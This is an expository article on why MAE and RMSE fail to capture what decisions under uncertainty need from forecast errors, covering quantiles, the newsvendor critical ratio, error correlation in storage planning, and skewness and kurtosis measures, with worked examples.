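# What MAE and RMSE leave out: describing forecast errors for decisions under uncertainty

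## What do MAE and RMSE measure?

A forecast is an estimate of a quantity that nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's sales of a spare part. A *point forecast* gives a single number. The *forecast error* is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the outcome exceeded the forecast. One error may be bad luck, so people who judge a forecasting method summarize many errors in an average, usually the mean absolute error (MAE) or the root mean squared error (RMSE). *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) still lists these as the two most popular accuracy measures for point forecasts.

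Many forecast users keep reserves, such as spare generating capacity or extra stock, to cover errors. How much they need depends on how large the errors can get, which way they go and whether bad days come in a row. The MAE and RMSE provide little of this information because of how they are calculated.

*Forecast verification*, an online guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates the measures with ten days of temperature forecasts in degrees Celsius. The guide subtracts the actual value from the forecast, as many practitioners do. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value instead gives the following errors.

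| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Actual | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error | −6 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The *bias* is the plain average of the errors. They sum to −8, so the bias is −0.8 °C, which means the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. Forecasts with zero bias can still be poor, because an error of −6 and an error of +6 cancel. The MAE drops the signs before averaging, so errors don't cancel, and gives 28/10 = 2.8 °C. The RMSE squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives √(100/10) ≈ 3.16 °C. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and they are equal only when every error has the same size.

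### Errors as a distribution

A histogram keeps more of the record. It sorts the errors into intervals and counts how many fall in each.

| Error (°C) | −6 to −4 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Dividing the counts by ten turns them into rough probabilities. With thousands of errors and narrow intervals, the histogram approaches a smooth curve, the probability distribution of the errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution, adding that distribution to the next point forecast gives a distribution for the outcome.

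Several numbers describe such a distribution. Its mean is the bias. Its *median* is the middle value, here −1.5 °C, halfway between the fifth and sixth errors in order of size. The *standard deviation* measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here 3.06 °C. A *quantile* is the value that the error stays below with a given probability, so the median is the 50% quantile. Nine of the ten errors are 3 °C or less and the tenth is 4 °C, so any value between 3 and 4 °C can be the 90% quantile. Ten errors provide almost no information about the 99% quantile, which an error exceeds one time in a hundred.

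The RMSE has an exact relation to the bias and the standard deviation. Write each error $e_i$ as the bias $\bar e$ plus its distance from the bias, then square and average. The cross term vanishes because the distances sum to zero, which leaves

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

The last term is the variance of the errors, the square of their standard deviation. Squared RMSE is therefore squared bias plus variance, which in the temperature example gives 10 = 0.64 + 9.36. For an unbiased forecast, the RMSE equals the standard deviation of the errors.

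Lowering every temperature forecast by 0.8 °C would have removed the bias and reduced the RMSE to 3.06 °C, the lowest value any constant shift can achieve. To minimize the MAE, the forecaster would have had to lower every forecast by 1.5 °C, the median error. That would have reduced the MAE to 2.6 °C, compared with 2.64 °C for a shift of 0.8 °C.

Squaring also gives large errors more weight. In *Error measures*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) describe ten months in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. One forecast is always 11. It has no bias, and its MAE and RMSE are both 1. Another follows the alternation but is half a unit too low every month. It has a bias of 0.5 but is more accurate, with an MAE and RMSE of 0.5. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, the second forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8,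 but it has the higher RMSE, 3.35 against 3. Whether one month in ten should reverse the ranking depends on whether that month matters to the user or was an anomaly.

### Which forecast minimises each score

The shifts of 0.8 and 1.5 degrees are a small case of a general rule. Suppose that a forecaster knows the whole distribution of the outcome $Y$ and has to choose one number $x$. The identity above, applied to $Y-x$, gives

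$$\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^2=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(\mathbb{E}Y-x)^2 .$$

The forecaster cannot affect the variance. The second term is zero when $x$ equals the mean, so the mean minimises the expected squared error.

Raising $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the absolute error by $\delta$ for every outcome below $x$ and reduces it by $\delta$ for every outcome above $x$. If more than half of the probability lies above $x$, the expected absolute error falls, and it keeps falling as $x$ rises until $x$ reaches the median, where half of the probability lies on each side.

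The mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution such as the normal, so the distinction doesn't matter there, but they differ in a skewed one. For example, suppose a spare part sells nothing in seven weeks out of ten and ten units in each of the other three. Its mean weekly demand is 3 and its median is 0. Two forecasters both know this, but one always forecasts 3 and the other always forecasts 0.

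| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the mean) | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 | √(0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49) ≈ 4.58 |
| 0 (the median) | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | √(0.3 × 100) ≈ 5.48 |

The forecaster who says 0 has a better MAE but a worse RMSE, although both forecasters have the same knowledge. Sales of slow-moving goods often follow a similar pattern. Kolassa and colleagues point out that if sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 0.6 per period, the median is again zero, so always forecasting zero gives the best expected MAE. That forecast is of no use to a shop deciding what to stock.

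In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2011) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset price from a skewed distribution whose spread changes from day to day. His "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean each day, while his "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The margin is thin, but a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the process should not lose to a constant. If the statistician forecasts the median of the same distribution instead, his MAE drops to 0.86 and he beats the pessimist.

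### Matching the score to the forecast

Gneiting concludes that a score means little unless it fits the feature of the distribution that the forecaster was supposed to report. He makes this precise with the idea of a *consistent* scoring function. Let $S(x,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting $x$ when $y$ occurs. The function is consistent for a feature $T$, such as the mean, if for every distribution in the class considered

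$$\mathbb{E}\,S(t,Y)\le \mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y)\quad\text{for all } x,$$

where $t$ is the value of $T$ for that distribution. In other words, nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the feature. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. For other quantiles the penalty has to be lopsided. To obtain the quantile with probability $\alpha$, charge $\alpha$ per unit when the outcome exceeds the forecast and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it falls short. The balancing argument for the median then stops at the point with probability $\alpha$ below it. With $\alpha = 0.95$, an outcome above the forecast costs nineteen times as much per unit as one below.

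Some features have no consistent score. Gneiting proves this for the average of the worst outcomes beyond a quantile, a common measure of financial risk. Other features have many consistent scores, and two imperfect forecasts may rank differently under them. Ehm and colleagues (2016) developed the Murphy diagram, a plot for checking whether the ranking changes. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) places the diagram in a long line of work connecting forecast scores with decisions.

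Whoever commissions a forecast can avoid this problem by either announcing the score beforehand or naming the feature of the distribution they want. People often do neither. Gneiting cites the US Census Bureau's plans to judge its population estimates by several measures, including the RMSE and the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the actual value. No single set of estimates can be optimal for both. The percentage error strongly favours low forecasts. For rolls of a fair die, Kolassa and colleagues calculate that always forecasting 3.5, the true mean, gives an expected percentage error of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%.

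The same mismatch can enter when a model learns from data. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5. Training on squared error pushes a model's forecasts towards the mean, and training on absolute error pushes them towards the median, so the training objective ought to match the final score. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) reports that some machine-learning papers compare methods by MAE after training only their own method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error, which biases the comparison in favour of the new method.

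Researchers still disagree about which score to put first. In electricity markets, *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) relies mainly on the RMSE, because market participants usually care about the expected price and forecasters should therefore report it. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) prefers linear measures such as the MAE, because trading profits and costs mostly rise in proportion to the error.

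### Quality and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, draws a wider distinction between three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is agreement between a forecast and what the forecaster believes, which differs from the consistency of a scoring function. *Quality* is agreement between forecasts and outcomes, and MAE and RMSE each measure an aspect of it. *Value* is the benefit someone gains by using the forecast to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy as saying that forecasts have no intrinsic value and acquire value only by influencing decisions.

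A forecast's quality does not determine its value. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but changes nobody's plans. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns scores badly, yet it can still help the person who writes the public forecast.

A battery operator who buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive uses the forecast to choose the hours. A forecast that is too high by the same amount all day still identifies the right hours. Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, compared 192 forecasts of German hourly prices for each day. The rank correlation between error and profit was only about −0.17 for both RMSE and MAE. A measure of how far prices in the forecast's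 cheapest and most expensive hours were from prices in the true ones correlated with profit at −0.96. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), a study of trading in several markets, the method with the best RMSE in nearly all years and datasets also brought no better economic results.

Accuracy still matters. In another battery study, *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), the forecast with the highest MAE was also the least valuable. It carried past prices forward and captured 32.8% of the profit available with perfect foresight. Two more accurate forecasts captured 99.2% and 99.7%, and beyond that level further accuracy added almost nothing. A bad enough score is therefore a reliable warning, although small differences between good scores may not affect profit.

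### Why forecasters use a single number

There are good reasons to keep such scores. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook, say the MAE is popular because it is easy to understand and compute. Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, defend the wish for one simple figure among officials who allocate budgets and members of the public who want to know how often the forecasts are right. They accept that any single score loses information, but worry that a forecaster who answers with many qualifications will seem to be hiding poor results.

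A single score also makes it easy to compare two methods that forecast the same series in the same units. A statistical test can check whether the difference in their average penalties is larger than chance would produce. Scores from different series can't be compared directly, because an MAE of 15 is excellent when average demand is 2,000 and poor when it is 30. Training also requires a single number, which the algorithm reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Squared and absolute error both provide one.

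Value is much harder to standardise, because it depends on what each user can do and what each error costs them. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), published nearly three decades after Murphy's essay, reports that there was still no standard procedure for measuring the economic effect of forecasts, in electricity or in forecasting generally. A weather service can compute an RMSE from its own records, but it cannot work out what its errors cost each of its millions of users.

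## How can forecasts with equal scores call for different decisions?

A single user can often estimate what forecast errors cost. A shop, for example, knows what it earns on a sale and what it loses on an unsold item. With those figures and the distribution of the forecast errors, it can work out how much stock to hold above or below the forecast. This is a *stochastic decision*, in which the user weighs the costs of the possible outcomes by their probabilities and chooses before the outcome is known. Danner and de Meer (2026) write in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* that such decisions need to account for skewness (the asymmetry of the errors), the behaviour of the tails, and the dependence between errors at different times.

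### The newsvendor rule

The simplest case is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by the evening, and buying too few means losing sales. Khanra, Soman and Bandyopadhyay (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis of the newsvendor model*, credit Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) with the first treatment of this inventory problem, although Edgeworth had applied similar reasoning to banks' cash reserves in 1888.

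Let $e$ be the forecast error and $b$ the buffer, the amount that the seller holds above the forecast. If $e$ exceeds $b$, the seller is short by $e-b$, and each missing unit costs $c_u$. If $e$ is below $b$, the surplus is $b-e$, and each surplus unit costs $c_o$. The expected cost is

$$C(b)=c_u\,\mathbb{E}(e-b)^+ + c_o\,\mathbb{E}(b-e)^+ ,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Now add one small unit to the buffer. With probability $F(b)$, the probability that the error is at most $b$, the extra unit is left over and costs $c_o$. With probability $1-F(b)$ it prevents a shortage and saves $c_u$. Adding units pays as long as $c_u(1-F(b))$ is larger than $c_oF(b)$, so the seller should stop at the buffer $b^*$ for which

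$$F(b^*)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The best buffer is therefore the quantile of the error at this probability, which textbooks call the *critical ratio*. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model* (Khanra and Soman, 2013) proves that the expected cost is convex in the quantity ordered, so there is only one minimum. Dividing the cost by $c_u+c_o$ gives the lopsided penalty for which the $\alpha$-quantile is the best forecast, with $\alpha$ equal to the critical ratio.

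*Betting on Uncertain Demand*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, applies the rule to a wetsuit. O'Neill buys the suit for \$110, sells it for \$190 and clears leftovers at \$90, so a missed sale costs \$80 and a leftover suit costs \$20. The critical ratio is therefore 80/(80 + 20) = 0.80, and the best order is the 80% quantile of demand. The forecast is 3,200 suits. From the ratios of actual to forecast demand for 33 wetsuits in the previous season, the slides derive a normal distribution for demand with a mean of 3,192 and a standard deviation of 1,181. Its 80% quantile is about 4,196. The errors (actual minus forecast) have a bias of −8 and an 80% quantile of 996, so the best order is the forecast plus 996.

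The slides give an expected profit of \$202,000 for an order of 3,000 suits. The same formulas give about \$208,000 for ordering the forecast quantity and \$222,000 for ordering 4,196. With the same forecast and errors, the best order would be about 2,200 if a missed sale cost \$20 and a leftover suit cost \$80.

Many people find it hard to depart from the forecast when ordering. In experiments by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), managers ordered too little when the best order was above mean demand and too much when it was below. Khanra and Soman show that ordering too little costs more than ordering too much by the same amount when the demand distribution is symmetric with a single peak and the critical ratio is above one half. For the wetsuit, ordering 1,000 suits too few would reduce expected profit by about \$14,000, and ordering 1,000 too many would reduce it by about \$9,000.

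Greater uncertainty can call for holding more stock or less. Gerchak and Mossman (1992) showed that stretching the demand distribution around its mean raises the best order if the critical ratio exceeds the probability that demand falls below its mean, and lowers it if the ratio is smaller. A seller with thin margins should therefore order less when the forecast is less reliable.

The relevant distribution is the one for the day in question. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) treats it as well known that the best order is the critical quantile of demand given current conditions, such as the season or the price. An error distribution pooled over all days gives the right buffer only if the errors are similarly distributed on each day.

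### Errors that mirror each other

Suppose two forecasts, A and B, have errors of the same sizes but opposite signs. Let $X$ be an exponential variable with mean 1, a positive quantity that exceeds any positive value $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The error of forecast A is $X-1$, so the outcome is usually a little below the forecast and occasionally far above it. The error of forecast B is $1-X$, which reverses these directions.

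Both forecasts have a bias of zero. The standard deviation of $X$ is 1, so both have an RMSE of 1. Changing an error's sign does not change its absolute value, so both have the same MAE, 2/2.718 ≈ 0.736.

The errors of A and B have different quantiles. The error of A is at most $b$ with probability $1-e^{-(1+b)}$, and setting this equal to the critical ratio $\alpha$ gives a buffer of $-\ln(1-\alpha)-1$. The error of B is at most $b$ when $X$ is at least $1-b$. For $b$ up to 1, this has probability $e^{-(1-b)}$, so the buffer is $1+\ln\alpha$.

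| Critical ratio | Buffer for A | Buffer for B | Buffer for normal errors with RMSE 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 3.61 | 0.99 | 2.33 |

At 95%, the user of A needs more than twice the buffer of the user of B. At 80%, the user of B needs a slightly larger buffer, and the two curves cross at about 84%. Knowing that the large errors are positive is therefore not enough to tell which forecast needs more stock, because the costs determine how far into the tail the buffer must reach.

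The critical ratio is 95% when a missing unit costs 19 and a surplus unit costs 1. With the right buffer for each forecast, the expected cost is then 3.00 for A and 0.97 for B, even though their MAE and RMSE are equal. If the user of A held B's buffer of 0.95, shortages would occur 14% of the time instead of 5%, and the expected cost would rise by 27% to 3.80. If the user of B held A's buffer of 2.00, they would never run short but would pay about twice as much as necessary. If surpluses were more expensive than shortages, B would have the higher expected cost.

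### The same errors in a different order

Even a complete histogram of the errors doesn't show the order in which they occurred. The table below shows two short runs of hourly errors in electricity demand forecasts, in megawatt-hours (MWh).

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first run | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors in the second run | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
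| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both runs have a bias of 0, an MAE of 1, an RMSE of 1 and the same quantiles. A power station that can raise or lower its output by 1 MW can cover the errors in either run. A battery has to deliver 2 MWh before it can recharge in the first run, but only 1 MWh in the second. The difference grows when errors keep the same sign for longer. Twelve hours at +1 followed by twelve at −1 require the battery to deliver 12 MWh before it can recharge, while a day of alternating errors still requires only 1 MWh.

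In *Storage Scheduling with Stochastic Uncertainties* (2018), the stored energy must stay between a lower and an upper limit at every time step. It deviates from its planned level by the sum of all earlier power errors multiplied by the length of a step. Because load errors at different times are correlated, the distribution of that sum is hard to compute. The paper therefore uses either probabilistic forecasts of the cumulative energy itself or scenarios, each a possible path of future values.

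Ignoring correlation between hourly errors can have a large effect on real power systems. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, calculated bands meant to contain the sum of a day's 24 load errors on 95% of days. When he sized the bands from the variance of each hour, as if the errors were independent, the sum fell outside on 47.6% of days in New England and 55.6% in PJM, a system in the eastern United States. When he used the joint distribution of the hourly errors, it fell outside on 6.1% and 5.2% of days. Both calculations used the same point forecasts, so the MAE and RMSE were also the same. Only the second accounted for the correlation between errors, which made the standard deviation of the daily sum more than three times what independent errors would produce.

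Haessig, Multon and colleagues reached a similar result by simulation in *Energy storage sizing for wind power*. They modelled a wind farm that commits to its output a day ahead and uses storage to meet that commitment, and they varied how strongly successive forecast errors were correlated. Ignoring the correlation could lead to a storage capacity ten times too small.

### How far the RMSE limits the buffer

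The RMSE does place a ceiling on the buffer for a single period. Suppose that the errors are unbiased, so their standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the RMSE. For any positive $b$ and $t$, an error of at least $b$ makes $(e+t)^2$ at least $(b+t)^2$. The average of $(e+t)^2$ is $\sigma^2+t^2$. A quantity that is never negative cannot reach a given level more often than its average divided by that level, so

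$$P(e\ge b)\le\frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(b+t)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sigma^2/b$, which gives *Cantelli's inequality*:

$$P(e\ge b)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+b^2}.$$

At $b=\sqrt{19}\,\sigma$ the right-hand side is 5%, so the 95% quantile of unbiased errors is at most about 4.36 times the RMSE. For normal errors it is 1.645 times the RMSE.

No lower ceiling holds for all distributions. Errors of +4.36 one time in twenty and −0.23 the rest of the time have zero bias and an RMSE of 1. If the large error becomes slightly rarer, the 95% quantile drops from 4.36 to about −0.23. So the RMSE alone does not determine whether a user who accepts a shortage one time in twenty should hold more or less than the forecast.

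Such distributions are extreme, and knowing a little more about the errors narrows the range considerably. If the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the ceiling to 2.81 times the RMSE. A user who assumes normal errors and holds 1.645 times the RMSE expects a shortage 5% of the time. By Cantelli's inequality, the true rate could be as high as 27%, and if the distribution has a single peak, it could be up to 12%. The rate is 7% for forecast A above and zero for forecast B. Planners who know only the mean and the standard deviation can also prepare for the worst case directly, as Scarf's rule for ordering stock does.

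The MAE gives a looser upper bound. If a forecast is unbiased, its positive errors contribute half of the MAE. If errors of at least $b$ occur 5% of the time, they contribute at least $0.05b$ to that half, so $b$ cannot exceed ten times the MAE.

Forecasters who have both scores can also look at their ratio. For unbiased normal errors, the MAE is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.798$ of the RMSE. It is 0.866 for errors spread evenly over an interval around zero and 0.736 for the exponential example. A ratio well below 0.8 is weak evidence that a few large errors account for much of the RMSE. It doesn't show which side the large errors are on, since A and B have the same ratio. A ratio of 0.798 also doesn't mean that errors are normal. Errors that are zero 36% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be +1.25 or −1.25 times the RMSE have almost the same ratio, but their 99% quantile is 1.25 times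 the RMSE, compared with 2.33 times for normal errors.

### Which feature each decision needs

The cost structure of a decision determines what its user has to know about the errors.

| Decision | Feature of the errors |
|---|---|
| The cost grows with the square of the miss | Mean |
| Each unit costs the same on either side | Median |
| One order, with different unit costs for shortage and surplus | Quantile at the critical ratio |
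| A reserve that must suffice with a set probability | Quantile at that probability |
| Stock that must meet a set share of demand, or capital to cover heavy losses | Average beyond a threshold |
| A battery or a schedule over several periods | Joint distribution of the errors along the path |

A *chance constraint* requires that a reserve suffice with a set probability. Users often prefer one when they cannot put a price on a shortage. If the accepted risk is $\varepsilon$, the smallest buffer $b$ that satisfies $P(e>b)\le\varepsilon$ is the quantile at $1-\varepsilon$. The constraint still implies a price for a shortage. Seoul National University calculates that O'Neill would have to order 5,944 wetsuits to have enough with 99% probability. By the newsvendor rule, that order is optimal only if a missed sale costs \$1,980, which is 99 times as much as a leftover suit. At the actual prices,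 it would reduce the expected profit from \$222,000 to about \$200,000.

When a decision covers several periods, the user also has to decide whether the probability applies to each period or to all of them together. A reserve that fails in 5% of hours fails at least once on 71% of days if the hours are independent, but on only 5% of days if all 24 hours always fail together. Nikseresht places chance constraints on the power reserves in each hour and on the cumulative energy that a pumped-storage plant must absorb. Schedules based on the joint distribution of the errors broke the plant's energy limit on 4.1% of days in New England and 8.5% in PJM. Schedules that ignored correlations broke it on 36.7% of days in New England and 57.5% in PJM.

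A chance constraint does not distinguish a shortage of one unit from a shortage of a thousand. When the size matters, the natural measure is the *expected shortage*, $\mathbb{E}(e-b)^+$, the average number of missing units, counting periods without a shortage as zero. Shops often express it through the *fill rate*, the share of demand met from stock. With 4,196 wetsuits, O'Neill runs out in one season in five, but the expected shortage is only about 130 suits, so the fill rate is 96%. A manager who promised customers 95% availability would need to know whether that meant the share of seasons without a shortage or the fill rate.

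*Expected shortfall* is the average of the worst outcomes beyond a quantile. Investors also call it conditional value-at-risk. The Basel rules on market risk, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes, require banks that use their own models to calculate it every day at the 97.5th percentile, so it averages the worst 2.5% of losses. It is closely related to the newsvendor problem. For unbiased errors, the expected surplus equals $b$ plus the expected shortage, so dividing the newsvendor's cost by $c_o$ gives

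$$\frac{C(b)}{c_o}=b+\frac{\mathbb{E}(e-b)^+}{1-\alpha}.$$

The buffer that minimises this expression is the quantile at $\alpha$, and the minimum is the expected shortfall beyond that quantile. The costs of 3.00 and 0.97 for forecasts A and B are therefore also the averages of their worst 5% of errors. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this link in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to choose investment portfolios, calculating the quantile and minimising the average beyond it in one step. The expected shortfall determines what the uncertainty costs the seller even when they hold the right amount, which is the quantile.

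### When the MAE or RMSE is the right criterion

The MAE is the right score when a user acts on the forecast without adjusting it and each unit of error costs the same whether the forecast is too high or too low. If that cost is \$5 per unit, the average cost is \$5 times the MAE. If the cost instead grows with the square of the error, the RMSE is the right score, because the average cost is then proportional to the squared RMSE. In both cases, forecasts A and B are equally good, regardless of their skewness.

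Either score also works when the competing forecasts are unbiased and their errors have the same shape, differing only in scale. If one forecast's errors behave like another's multiplied by two, then every quantile, every expected shortfall and the smallest achievable newsvendor cost double as well. For normal errors, that smallest cost is

$$C(b^*)=(c_u+c_o)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma ,$$

where $z$ is the standard normal quantile at the critical ratio and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For the wetsuit it comes to about \$33,000, and halving the standard deviation would save half of that. A user who needs a ranking of methods with similar errors can then rely on the RMSE, although setting the buffer still requires the quantile. For storage, the errors must also follow one another in the same way.

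The RMSE is also useful when someone will later add up the forecasts. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but medians and other quantiles do not generally add up. The spare part, for example, has a mean weekly demand of 3 and a median of 0. A wholesaler who supplies a hundred shops can add up their mean forecasts and expect to sell 300 units a week, whereas adding up the median forecasts gives zero.

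## How are the skewness and tails of errors measured?

The errors of forecasts A and B mirror each other, so their bias, MAE and RMSE are equal. Averages of higher powers can separate them. Let $m_r=\frac1n\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^r$ be the average $r$-th power of the errors' distance from the bias, so that $m_2$ is the variance. The sample skewness and kurtosis are

$$g_1=\frac{m_3}{m_2^{3/2}},\qquad g_2=\frac{m_4}{m_2^{2}} .$$

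The denominators remove the units. Skewness is positive when the large errors lie mostly above the average, because cubing a deviation from the average keeps its sign. It is 2 for forecast A and −2 for forecast B. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which removes the sign, so it is 9 for both forecasts, compared with 3 for normal errors. Kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus one, so strongly asymmetric errors also have high kurtosis. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025) point out in *Severe problems with kurtosis* that Excel and most statistical packages subtract 3 and return the *excess kurtosis*, so it helps to check which version a table contains.

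The ten temperature errors have a skewness of 0.02 and a kurtosis of 1.9. Two of them, −6 and 4, account for 75% of the sum of fourth powers. The errors are not symmetric, since their median is −1.5 and their mean is −0.8. Their skewness is close to zero because the single error of −6 happens to offset several moderate positive ones.

### Kurtosis does not measure the peak

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the errors after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Errors within one standard deviation of the mean add little to it because their fourth powers are below 1. For normal errors, which have a kurtosis of 3, the 68% in that range contribute only 0.11, while the fewer than 5% beyond two standard deviations contribute 1.65. This supports the argument of Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, that kurtosis contains almost no information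 about the peak and can only be read as a measure of how extreme the tails are. Textbooks long described it as the "peakedness" of a distribution, and many websites still do.

A distribution with a flat peak can have a very high kurtosis. If errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on 99% of days and are +10 or −10 on the rest, the top of the distribution is flat, but the kurtosis is about 57.

Balanda and MacGillivray (1988), in *Kurtosis*, prefer a looser definition: the movement of probability from the "shoulders" of a distribution into both its centre and its tails. This helps to explain why people still read kurtosis as peakedness. If the tails become heavier while the standard deviation stays fixed, other errors must move closer to the mean, and the curve often looks more pointed.

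Kurtosis also doesn't determine how quickly the tails decay. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a variable that takes only the values $-a$, 0 and $a$. It has no tails beyond $\pm a$, yet its kurtosis grows without limit as the two outer values become rarer. If each outer value has a probability of one sixth, the kurtosis is exactly 3, as for a normal distribution. A high kurtosis can also come from a spread that changes from day to day, even when each day's errors are normal.

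### The effect of a single error

Kurtosis raises each error's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so one error can dominate the result. This happens, for example, when an error of 8 is added to 99 errors that closely resemble a standard normal sample.

| Measure | 99 errors | With the error of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Skewness | 0 | 2.3 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 16 |
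| Quartile skewness | 0 | 0.00 |
| Ratio of outer to inner quantiles | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| L-skewness | 0 | 0.10 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The last four measures, explained below, are much steadier.

Even in large samples, skewness and kurtosis can depend heavily on a few extreme values. *On More Robust Estimation of Skewness and Kurtosis* (Kim and White, 2003) studied 5,085 daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Excluding the crash of October 1987 lowered the kurtosis from 56.6 to 9.8 and changed the skewness from −2.39 to −0.26. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) reports that removing one value from a longer series of returns on the same index lowered the kurtosis by about 6.

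Deleting the outlier is right only if it is a mistake, such as a faulty meter reading. If a real storm caused the error of 8, it is the kind of error the user holds a reserve for. Kim and White add that identifying outliers by eye can invalidate later statistical tests.

### Standard errors that assume normality

For $n$ independent normal errors, the standard error is about $\sqrt{6/n}$ for the skewness and $\sqrt{24/n}$ for the kurtosis. With 100 errors these are 0.24 and 0.49, and with 1,000 they are 0.08 and 0.15. The kurtosis of 16 in the table is therefore about 27 standard errors above 3, which is strong evidence that the errors are not normal. The standard error of 0.49 does not justify a margin of ±1 around the estimate of 16, because the formula holds only for normal errors.

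The sampling variance of the kurtosis depends on the average eighth power of the errors, which heavy tails can make infinite. For example, Student's t distribution is bell-shaped, with tails that get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, falls. Only averages of powers below $\nu$ are finite. At $\nu=5$ the kurtosis is 9, but the average eighth power is infinite, so the usual standard error is meaningless. At $\nu=4$ or less the kurtosis itself is infinite. The kurtosis calculated from a sample is still finite, but it tends to grow as more errors are added.

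Sample size also limits the measured kurtosis, which cannot exceed $n-2+1/(n-1)$ for $n$ errors. It reaches this maximum when all but one of the errors are identical. Ten errors therefore cannot have a kurtosis above about 8.1, even if they come from forecast A, whose true kurtosis is 9.

Simulations confirm that sample kurtosis is usually too low when tails are heavy. In *Robust measures of skewness and kurtosis for macroeconomic and financial time series*, Bastianin (2019) drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The true kurtosis of this distribution is 9, but the average sample kurtosis was about 4.6 in samples of 50, 6.8 in samples of 250 and 8.4 in samples of 5,000.

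Vidmar and Vratanar tested the standard 95% confidence intervals for kurtosis on 1,000 samples of 100 values from a lognormal distribution, which is strongly skewed. None of the intervals contained the true kurtosis of about 114, and none could have, because the kurtosis of a sample of 100 values cannot exceed 98. They conclude that estimating kurtosis reliably takes thousands of observations, and they advise against routinely using it to decide whether data are normal.

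### Measures based on quantiles

Quantiles give a sturdier measure of asymmetry. Write $Q_p$ for the quantile at probability $p$, choose a probability $\alpha$ below one half, and compare the distances from the median to the quantiles on either side:

$$S(\alpha)=\frac{(Q_{1-\alpha}-Q_{0.5})-(Q_{0.5}-Q_{\alpha})}{Q_{1-\alpha}-Q_{\alpha}} .$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for a symmetric distribution. With $\alpha=0.25$ it is Bowley's quartile skewness. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is usually called Kelly's measure, according to the documentation of *rquest* (2024), a software package that calculates tests and confidence intervals for such quantities.

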